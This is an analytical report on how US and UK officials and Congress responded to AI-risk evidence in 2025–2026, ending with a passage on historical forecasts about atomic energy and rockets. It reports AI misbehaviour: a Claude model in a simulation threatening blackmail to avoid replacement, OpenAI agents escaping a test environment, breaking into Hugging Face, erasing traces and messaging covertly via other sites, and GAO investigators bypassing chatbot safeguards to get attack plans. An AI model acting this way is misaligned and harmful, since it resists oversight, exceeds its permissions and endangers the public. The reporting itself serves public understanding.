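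The order set a 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary review (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (5 August 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The secrecy makes it hard to tell how many models the government examined or whether an examination ever delayed a release.

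### Classified systems and access restrictions

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had got into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, in joint tests by Anthropic and US intelligence services. The official said this did not mean Mythos could have broken into the systems in that time. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported both statements.

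The two accounts have very different implications. A flaw in one defense is a reason to fix it, but an attacker may still have to get past several others. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether Warner overstated the result or the official played it down. People with access to the classified findings may have had much stronger evidence than AISI's public tests provided.

Two days after Warner's statement, the US government cited national security and barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone, according to Cumhuriyet. The ban was compulsory, unlike the review Trump had approved eleven days earlier. So although the administration opposed licensing, it was willing to restrict particular models directly, at least when it saw a threat to national security.

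### The "hoax" posts and the September accord

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. During the summer, more researchers and executives warned about the pace of AI development, and by mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for companies to slow down together.

Trump rejected these calls on 14 September. In posts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing bad things and had enormous criminal and regulatory power over them.

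These posts do not necessarily mean that Trump had changed his mind since June. The June order concerned hacking, and a person can believe that AI helps hackers without believing that it could take over the world. Trump objected to new rules that could slow American companies down, but not to all government intervention, since he boasted of having intervened himself.

Sacks again questioned the companies' motives. He said he would support a company that slowed down because its own unreleased models frightened it, but that it did not need a regulator's permission to do so. He added that companies could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so their interest in slowing down was not purely altruistic. That may be true, but a company that fears being sued over an attack presumably thinks the attack is possible. A financial motive for caution is therefore a weaker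 reason to doubt a warning than a financial motive to exaggerate how good a product is.

Meanwhile, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

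The US government was also considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported that in early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead in AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it.

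The accord was still voluntary in December, but the task force had agreed on some deadlines with the companies. The companies were to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises, though the December announcement did not mention a penalty for missing them.

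### The federal testing centre

The US government had its own civilian testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. By May, CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA. It used to publish some of its findings.

After Mythos, the White House wanted more control over this work. In April, it forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials blamed the dispute with Anthropic. The week after Trump signed the June order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The article describes the order as a win for Cairncross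 and Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in government evaluations of models. Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. An official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November, the centre still had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Its annual budget of $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

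Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since results can reach the president faster while fewer people outside government see them. Secrecy also has a security purpose, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. But CAISI's reports on model performance had given outsiders something to compare with the companies' claims, and motive sceptics lost that when publication stopped.

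### How much did Mythos cause?

The order of events and the records allow some process tracing. The bank meeting is most clearly linked to Mythos, because it took place on the day of the announcement and people who knew about the meeting said it was about the model. Voters' worries about AI do not explain the meeting well, because officials held it in private and the press only found out later. Canada's central bank also met the country's large banks about the model, which makes explanations based only on American politics less likely.

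The link to the June order is weaker. Gökmen (2026), relaying an Axios report for the Anadolu news agency, says that work on a framework for testing AI was under way before Mythos, so the administration might have issued some order anyway. However, the order concentrated on hacking, software repairs and hidden flaws, which fits the concern that Mythos raised. The best evidence would be a draft from before April. If it contained a review of models before release, Mythos probably affected the timing more than the content.

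The midterm elections may help explain the September accord, which Trump presented in public a few weeks before the vote, but they don't explain the June order well. Only a minority of American voters viewed AI positively, and many feared for their jobs or blamed data centres for higher energy bills. An order aimed mainly at those voters would probably have addressed jobs or energy prices. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* had noted in the spring that the midterms might affect the framework's prospects.

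The dispute with Anthropic could explain why CAISI's director lost his job and perhaps why the June restrictions applied to Anthropic's models. It is a poor explanation for the voluntary review, which covered every leading developer. The government also had a reason to cooperate with Anthropic, because it wanted to use Mythos. After officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, the White House became friendlier towards the company and considered ways for agencies to get around the existing ban on its products. An official who wants a powerful model for the government's own defences has reason to believe the test results, but also to avoid rules that might drive the developer away.

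By September, too many other influences were present to attribute the accord to Mythos with any confidence. OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a widely read warning, and the companies were asking for coordination. The Mythos results may have made officials take these later events more seriously, but nobody has published records that would show it.

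### Which officials changed

The table separates what each official appears to believe from what they said government should do and what they did.

| Official | Belief | Policy position | Action | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Reportedly became worried about attacks on payment systems | Wanted security to count for more in evaluating models | Warned the banks | Yes, at least until June, when the order gave the Treasury a leading role |
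| Jerome Powell | Not known beyond the warning | Not known | Warned the banks | He was no longer Fed chair by July |
| JD Vance | Reportedly alarmed about attacks on local services | Called for companies to work together; no known support for compulsory rules | Called the heads of AI companies | Unclear after April |
| Sean Cairncross | Treated the models as a security problem; earlier view not known | Wanted more say over evaluations | Led the response and helped stop CAISI's public reports | Yes, he was still helping to manage the centre in October |
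| David Sacks | Accepted that the tools could find flaws but doubted a catastrophe | No change: opposed a government approval process | Reportedly lobbied against the May draft | Yes, he repeated his position in September |
| Donald Trump | No sign of a change on AI takeover, which he called a hoax | No change on compulsory licensing | Signed the voluntary review and the accord | Yes, work on the accord continued in December |

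Trump, Vance and Sacks are the most useful cases because all three had opposed regulation before Mythos. Only Vance reportedly became much more worried, and the evidence comes from people describing one phone call. Sacks kept his position throughout. Trump did more than he had before Mythos, but except for the June restrictions, he chose measures that companies could decline.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos changed Bessent's and Cairncross's beliefs or gave them a stronger argument for something they already wanted. An official responsible for cybersecurity gains funding and authority when cybersecurity becomes urgent. Their concern may still be sincere, but their actions are weaker evidence of a change of mind than similar actions by Sacks would have been.

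### The United Kingdom

The UK already had a government body, AISI, that could test the claims about Mythos. AISI had run the same hacking tests since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains, so it could compare the model with earlier ones on equal terms. UK officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of the model, and anyone could read AISI's results and its reservations about them.

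AISI's published estimates also show that it changed its beliefs about AI capabilities in response to evidence, which is much harder to see among US officials. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

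AISI did not immediately announce a still faster trend, saying that the two models might be exceptions and that the estimates for longer tasks depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI revised its estimate as results arrived and explained how uncertain it still was, which is close to how an official should update.

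The most visible British response was AISI's advice to organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good records of activity. AISI also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Britain had better public evidence than the United States, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 did not list a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

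One possible reason is that AISI's results were a more direct argument for better security than for a law. The tests showed that weakly defended networks were vulnerable, and their owners could start fixing that at once. British ministers also have less power over the American companies that built Mythos and GPT-5.5. The two governments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of having public testers, but it does show that a government can have good evidence of a dangerous capability without deciding to legislate.

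## Demonstrations, briefings and incidents before the US Congress

Between February 2025 and November 2026, members of the US Congress learned about the dangers of AI from staged demonstrations, a real break-in by AI agents, researchers who came to warn them, and tests by Congress's watchdog. Most who responded strongly were already worried. A few Republicans joined the calls for action in September 2026, but the Speaker of the House argued against rushing. In early December, members still had not agreed on what a general AI safety law should contain.

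### Staged demonstrations

On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, held an exhibition in a House office building. Research groups from 14 universities let visitors try AI tools. According to *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the tools designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments.

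The visitors included Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, and many congressional staffers. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said he was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. His confidence is the only evidence of an effect, because the group's statement contains no survey of the visitors and no record of what they did afterwards. The group could have gathered better evidence by choosing which offices to invite at random. For example, if 100 offices had wanted to come, it could have invited 50 of them and later compared how many offices in each half sponsored an AI bill.

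In Anthropic's blackmail exercise, a simulation, a Claude model with access to a fictional company's email found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model then threatened to expose him. An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the remark on his blog.

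The team member hoped to reach people who had never thought about the risk, which is easier than persuading sceptics. Someone with no opinion on whether AI might misbehave can hear the story and start asking questions, but a sceptic will want to know how Anthropic set up the exercise. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* states that everything took place in controlled simulations and that the researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use.

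The model misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This counts against another possible objection, that the model was only playing along with an obvious test.

How much a legislator should conclude from the story also depends on how hard the researchers searched for it. They might have tried 50 scenarios and described one in which the model misbehaved. A model that misbehaves in 2% of scenarios has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.98^50), while a model that misbehaves in 20% of them is almost certain to. The second model is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to produce such a story, which hardly helps a legislator tell the two apart. In a single scenario picked at random, it would be 10 times as likely to misbehave. But one example would be enough to refute a company's claim that its safety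 training made blackmail impossible.

The example can also go out of date. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had written new training data in which fictional AI characters in similar situations behave differently and explain why. A legislator who repeats the story may be describing something that newer models no longer do in that scenario, though they might still behave badly in unfamiliar ones.

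The team member described the purpose of the exercise but did not say whether it worked. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment gives some reason to expect that a vivid story would attract legislators' attention, though neutral expert information attracted about as much in their study. Byrnes's argument that demonstrations correct only mistaken beliefs about algorithms would also apply to the blackmail story.

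### The Hugging Face breach

In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment, reached the internet, got into Hugging Face's systems and tried to erase the records of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that OpenAI's models had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that in September six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages.

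One legislator might conclude from this that OpenAI had built a poor test environment and should build a better one, while another might see an early case of people losing control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called the incident a "little Chernobyl". The Chernobyl reactor also failed during a test, though that accident killed people.

According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, by mid-September senators had begun investigating existential risks from AI and were working on a bipartisan bill that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. In the House, a bipartisan "kill switch" bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

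One of its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu, called what had happened pure science fiction and said that people must control AI, not the reverse, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. The bill addresses the fear that people could lose control, but a shutdown power helps only once someone has noticed a problem. If agents can use a wiki for two months unnoticed, detecting a problem may be harder than shutting the system down.

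The breach probably did not prompt all of this work. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Reuters in July that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks". Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits the same month. The public learned of the breach only in mid-July, and bills usually take longer than two weeks to write. The Mythos results had also been public since April. The breach may still have helped these bills by giving their sponsors a real case to cite.

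### A resignation and a closed briefing

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". An Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

The Anthropic researchers' warnings drew a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI companies' staff, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans, including some lawmakers who rarely spoke forcefully about AI.

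Coxon's resignation was evidence mainly because of who he was and what he gave up, since it contained no new measurement of what AI can do. A sceptic may suspect that an executive who talks about dangerous AI is advertising a powerful product, but a researcher who resigns has less to gain. His sincerity does not make him right, however. The two companies employ thousands of people, so at least one of them might well resign in alarm even if the danger were small.

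Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was one of the most prominent members to respond. He called the risk catastrophic and said he had been shocked the previous year when he asked Elon Musk on his podcast how likely AI was to destroy humanity and Musk answered 10% to 20%, according to Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*. So Cruz had heard an estimate at least as high as Hubinger's long before Coxon resigned. The news may have made him more willing to discuss the risk, or given him an occasion to, without changing how large he thought it was.

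Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of other events, because a member of Congress who spoke up that week could have been responding to any of them. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and California enacted a law on independent AI auditors. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. The midterm elections were also eight weeks away.

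Senator Bernie Sanders, though, gave a written reason for the briefing that followed. In a letter reported by Curi (2026) in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, he invited his colleagues to a private, hour-long session on 16 September, citing Coxon's post and saying that Congress needed serious discussions. Coxon therefore probably affected when the briefing took place, but Sanders already thought AI was dangerous. In April, he had hosted a panel of American and Chinese researchers and warned of "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

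The speakers offered different kinds of evidence. Ajeya Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach, so she could tell senators what the agents had done. Hinton and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, could give expert judgement on where the technology was heading. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, so the list of speakers left out people with an interest in selling AI, but also those who knew most about the companies' unreleased models and safeguards.

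Afterwards, Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He argued that AI was now designing better AI, and that forecasts of superintelligence had shortened from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, with many researchers now expecting it within only a few years. The forecasts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because researchers read the same results and talk to one another, so their forecasts are not independent. Even if superintelligence is a few years away, Congress does not necessarily have only one year to act, because that deadline also depends on how long it takes to pass a law and put it into effect.

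Few of the people Sanders most needed to persuade attended. Republicans held more than 50 Senate seats, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who took part, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which relied on a report by NBC News. Because the session was a briefing and not a hearing, there was no transcript or sworn testimony, and the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters.

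Sanders said he saw a growing sense of urgency among members of Congress. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said these were the last minutes to gain real control over AI agents. Sanders organised the event, so his impression is weak evidence that it changed anyone's view. Kennedy's attendance suggests he was interested, but without a record of his views before and after, we can't say whether he left more worried.

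### The watchdog's tests

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the study. Four undercover investigators posed as people with bad intentions and tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. All four chatbots eventually produced proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Hassan said this took about 12 hours.

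This was an official test of products that anyone could use, and the GAO does not sell AI, so people who question the motives behind AI evaluations had less to object to than with a company's own results. They could still point out that a Democratic senator had commissioned the test, although she could not have made the chatbots fail.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the GAO had tested a months-old version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made its models considerably safer (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, 2026). That may be true, and the GAO could check it by repeating the test on current models. But the reply addresses the claim that ChatGPT is unsafe today better than the claim that companies release models before their safeguards are good enough, because the older version was also public.

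The test measured whether the safeguards held. To learn how much the chatbots would add to the danger, researchers would also need a comparison group that planned with only a search engine, like the internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. The GAO concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse was a growing risk. Hassan went further and said that if Congress did nothing, a major AI-assisted attack was a matter of "when – not if". She may be right, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and how often the police stop them, which a test of chatbots can't measure.

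Hassan told New Hampshire Public Radio that the findings were very concerning but "not entirely surprising" (NHPR, *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). The tests gave her little reason to change her view, because she had been raising concerns about AI for years. In 2023, she led colleagues in warning about AI-written scams and, later that month, questioned the GAO's chief data scientist about AI's safety risks at a Senate hearing (Manchester Ink Link, *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan on role of AI*).

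Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so Hassan was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027. As chair, she would have the authority to call the hearings she planned, and the GAO's findings gave her material for them. She also planned a law to stop companies from releasing new models until they had proved that their safeguards would prevent people from using the models to plan violence, and she wanted companies to report dangerous attempts at misuse to law enforcement.

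### Newly persuaded or more active

The table lists members whose responses to the events of 2026 are on record. If a member had already expressed concern before then, the later evidence is less likely to be what persuaded them.

| Member | Earlier record | Later statement or action | Newly persuaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Warned of an existential threat in April 2026 | Held the September briefing and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence | No, but more active |
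| Maggie Hassan, Democrat | Raised AI safety risks in 2023 | Planned hearings and a law on safeguards | No, but more active and soon to have more power |
| John Thune, Republican | Spoke of "catastrophic risks" in July 2026 | Kept working on a bill with Klobuchar | Not by Coxon's resignation; possibly by something earlier |
| Ted Cruz, Republican | Heard Musk's 10–20% estimate in 2025 | Pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks in a television interview | Possibly on policy, less likely on the risk |
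| Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Not known | Wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI" | Unclear |
| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Not known | Called for a special session on AI | Unclear |
| Mike Johnson, Republican | Not known | Opposed an emergency session | No sign of it |

Moran and Luna are the most likely to have really changed their minds, but only because less is known about their earlier views. Moran's statement also fits almost any policy, including one that helps AI companies grow. Luna asked for something specific that her own party's Speaker opposed, which is stronger evidence that she meant it.

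Some members responded by asking for more evidence. On 14 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the testing of advanced models and China's access to chips. Such a briefing would reach Republicans who did not want to attend an event organised by Sanders. It could also cover results that companies and agencies keep secret, such as the tests of classified systems that Senator Warner had described in June.

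### Reasons for holding back

Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. He said lawmakers should not panic and should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, without smothering innovation. He wanted Congress to meet the heads of the AI companies first. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that he preferred to speak of a "partnership" with them.

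Johnson can hold this position while accepting that AI is powerful and that the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who thinks AI will decide which country is stronger may worry more about losing the race as models improve, so another alarming test result could strengthen his position. Evidence about whether safety rules slow companies down, or about how close Chinese companies are, would be more relevant.

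His case against haste also had some practical support. The House had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, and nobody had published the text of the main Senate bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but a week later work on regulation in the Senate had stalled. A law written in four days could easily contain mistakes, and Congress might take years to correct them.

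If Hinton was right that Congress had about a year, waiting until the new Congress met in January would use up nearly a third of it. Johnson's argument about China applies much more strongly to some proposals than to others. The pause in developing advanced systems that Sanders wanted would stop American companies from improving their best models while Chinese companies carried on. A duty to report dangerous incidents would take some staff time but would hardly determine which country led in AI.

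Consulting the companies would not necessarily have led to inaction either, since OpenAI had just asked for mandatory rules. The risk is that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Gold and Wu found OpenAI the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

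Distrust of the companies can lead people to support opposite policies. A legislator who reasons like Dana Whitlock might oppose federal rules, suspecting that OpenAI wants them because smaller rivals would find them harder to meet. Warren concluded that Congress must pass laws because technology executives could not be relied on to police themselves. Showing either side that a model is dangerous would not resolve this disagreement, since they differ over whom the rules would serve.

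### What Congress had passed by December 2026

Congress had already passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But on the risks that Hinton, Coxon and the GAO had warned about, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills and drafts were in circulation on 4 December, with no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

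The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting and a kill switch. A reporting rule would have required companies to disclose events like the July 2026 break-in, and independent evaluators could repeat tests like the GAO's. Members had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

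Supporters of regulation expected more from the next Congress, partly for reasons unrelated to test results. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of advanced AI developers, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

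## Technology forecasts that were dismissed and came true

Some people who want governments to act on AI point to experts who dismissed earlier technologies. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when he heard that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Such stories can help officials only if they are accurate and the expert really did reject the forecast.

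A dismissed forecast has to pass four tests:

1. Someone made a specific claim on record, clear enough for others to check later.
2. Someone else rejected it on record before the outcome was known.
3. The person who rejected it had relevant expertise or authority.
4. We now know whether the claim came true.

Forecasts about a technology can be wrong even when the technology succeeds. Both supporters and opponents of the railways expected trains to replace horses, but the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

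### Popular examples that fail

Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced the line after seeing it in a company's magazine advertisements. The company referred him to two books, one from 1981 that gave no source and one from 1984 that cited the first.

Duell's real report for 1899 suggests that he expected invention to continue. It shows annual patents rising from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, and Duell asked Congress to help improve the patent system. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote in 1843 that progress seemed to foretell a time "when human improvement must end". But this was a rhetorical flourish about how fast patents were growing, and in the same report he listed fields where he expected more of them.

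*Everything that can be invented has been invented* (Popik) reprints a joke from *Punch's Almanack for 1899* that contains the exact words. In it, a visitor to a publisher's office asks for a clerk who can examine patents, and the office boy tells him there is no need for one. The matching year may explain how the line came to be attributed to Duell, though nobody has shown that it does. *Anecdote Origin* (O'Toole, 2023) also found no significant evidence for the story about either commissioner. Aviation Safety credits Duell with saying that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant. That quotation fits his report better, but it also needs a primary source.

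Popular lists of bad predictions mix several kinds of mistake. Three more examples in the table come from one such list, by ANZ Bluenotes (2017), which notes that there is no evidence Duell said the line attributed to him.

| Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| In 1901, H. G. Wells could not imagine a submarine doing anything but suffocating its crew | Wells was a novelist with no naval expertise |
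| In 1903, a bank president told Henry Ford's lawyer that the car was a fad | A banker may know about investments, but he was not an authority on engines |
| In 1995, Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet network connection, said the internet would collapse in 1996 | This was a forecast that failed, not the rejection of one that came true |

### Atomic energy

Wells's forecasts about atomic energy were more accurate than his forecasts about submarines. In his novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry runs on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war that begins in 1956. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he read the book in Berlin in 1932 and that it made a great impression on him, but that he regarded it as fiction.

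On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* reported that he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms (quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). He said that a proton could release much more energy than it carried, but that on average the experimenter would lose energy.

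Firing protons at atoms uses more energy than it releases because most protons miss. Suppose that a hit releases 50 times the energy spent on the proton, but only one proton in a million hits. The experimenter gets back 0.005% of the energy spent. A better proton gun would not change this much. According to Europhysics News (2011), Rutherford was certainly right about single reactions, and it took a chain reaction to change the situation.

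It is less clear how broadly Rutherford meant the remark. In one version, he limited it to present means and knowledge. The cable printed two days later in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) has no such limit and carries the headline "A Theory Exploded". But Rutherford did make the broader claim in a 1939 biography, quoted in a footnote to Szilard's memoir, where he says that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercial value and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". He was already doubtful in a 1923 newspaper interview, *The Power of the Atom*.

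Szilard read about the speech in London and was thinking about it while crossing a street when he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it does protons. Each reaction also provides the neutrons for the next, so nobody has to supply energy for each hit. If every neutron produced two, 80 rounds of doubling would turn one neutron into about 10^24, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

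Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass implied that it could break apart and release a neutron, but the calculation relied on an incorrect published mass for helium. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had observed. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for a systematic search of the elements.

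In 1938, Szilard tested indium, but it did not work either, and he gave up. On 21 December, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiments that revealed nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after absorbing a neutron. Szilard saw at once that the fragments should release more neutrons, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling the withdrawal.

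Anyone who rejected Szilard's plan in 1934 would therefore have had good reasons, and by the end of 1938 Szilard himself agreed with them. Chemists who were not looking for a chain reaction made the discovery that revived the idea. Szilard's advantage was that he had already worked out what to do if someone found an element that could sustain one.

Fermi said "Nuts!" a few weeks after that discovery. When Szilard and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked him to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that "we may die of it." Szilard recorded this exchange about two decades later, so the wording may not be exact.

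If the account is accurate, Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance and did not call it impossible. One in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, so the outcome alone does not prove his estimate wrong. Rabi objected to Fermi's word "remote". By the break-even rule, a 10% chance justifies any precaution that would prevent a loss more than ten times the precaution's cost. Fermi also seems to have thought the idea deserved a test, since he had already come up with it independently and soon set up his own experiment.

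Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons on 3 March 1939. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* states that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. That is true of the reactor built that year, but it leaves out the failures with beryllium, indium and the combination of uranium and water that Szilard and Fermi studied in 1939. Omitting those failures makes the forecast look much more certain than it was.

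According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might make it possible to release atomic energy, and hid this to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford did fear people might unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. That fear gives him a motive, but it does not show that he misled anyone. What he said about proton experiments was correct, so deception isn't needed to explain it. Deception would do more to explain the claim about "ever". A private letter from before 1933 in which he took atomic weapons seriously would be much better evidence. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's stated position differed from his belief, so he is a poor example of an expert who failed to see what was coming.

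### Rockets

In 1919, the American physicist Robert Goddard published calculations of how high a rocket could climb. He also proposed sending one to the Moon with enough flash powder to make its impact visible through a telescope. The New York Times editorial *A Severe Strain on Credulity* (1920) accepted that his rocket could reach the upper atmosphere and called it promising. But the editorial claimed that the rocket could not speed up in space, because it would have only a vacuum to push against, and mocked Goddard for lacking knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools".

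This was a plain mistake in physics. A rocket moves forward because it throws gas backwards, and it does so whether or not there is air behind it. The equation for its change in speed, leaving out gravity and air resistance, contains nothing about the surroundings:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch / weight after burning the fuel)

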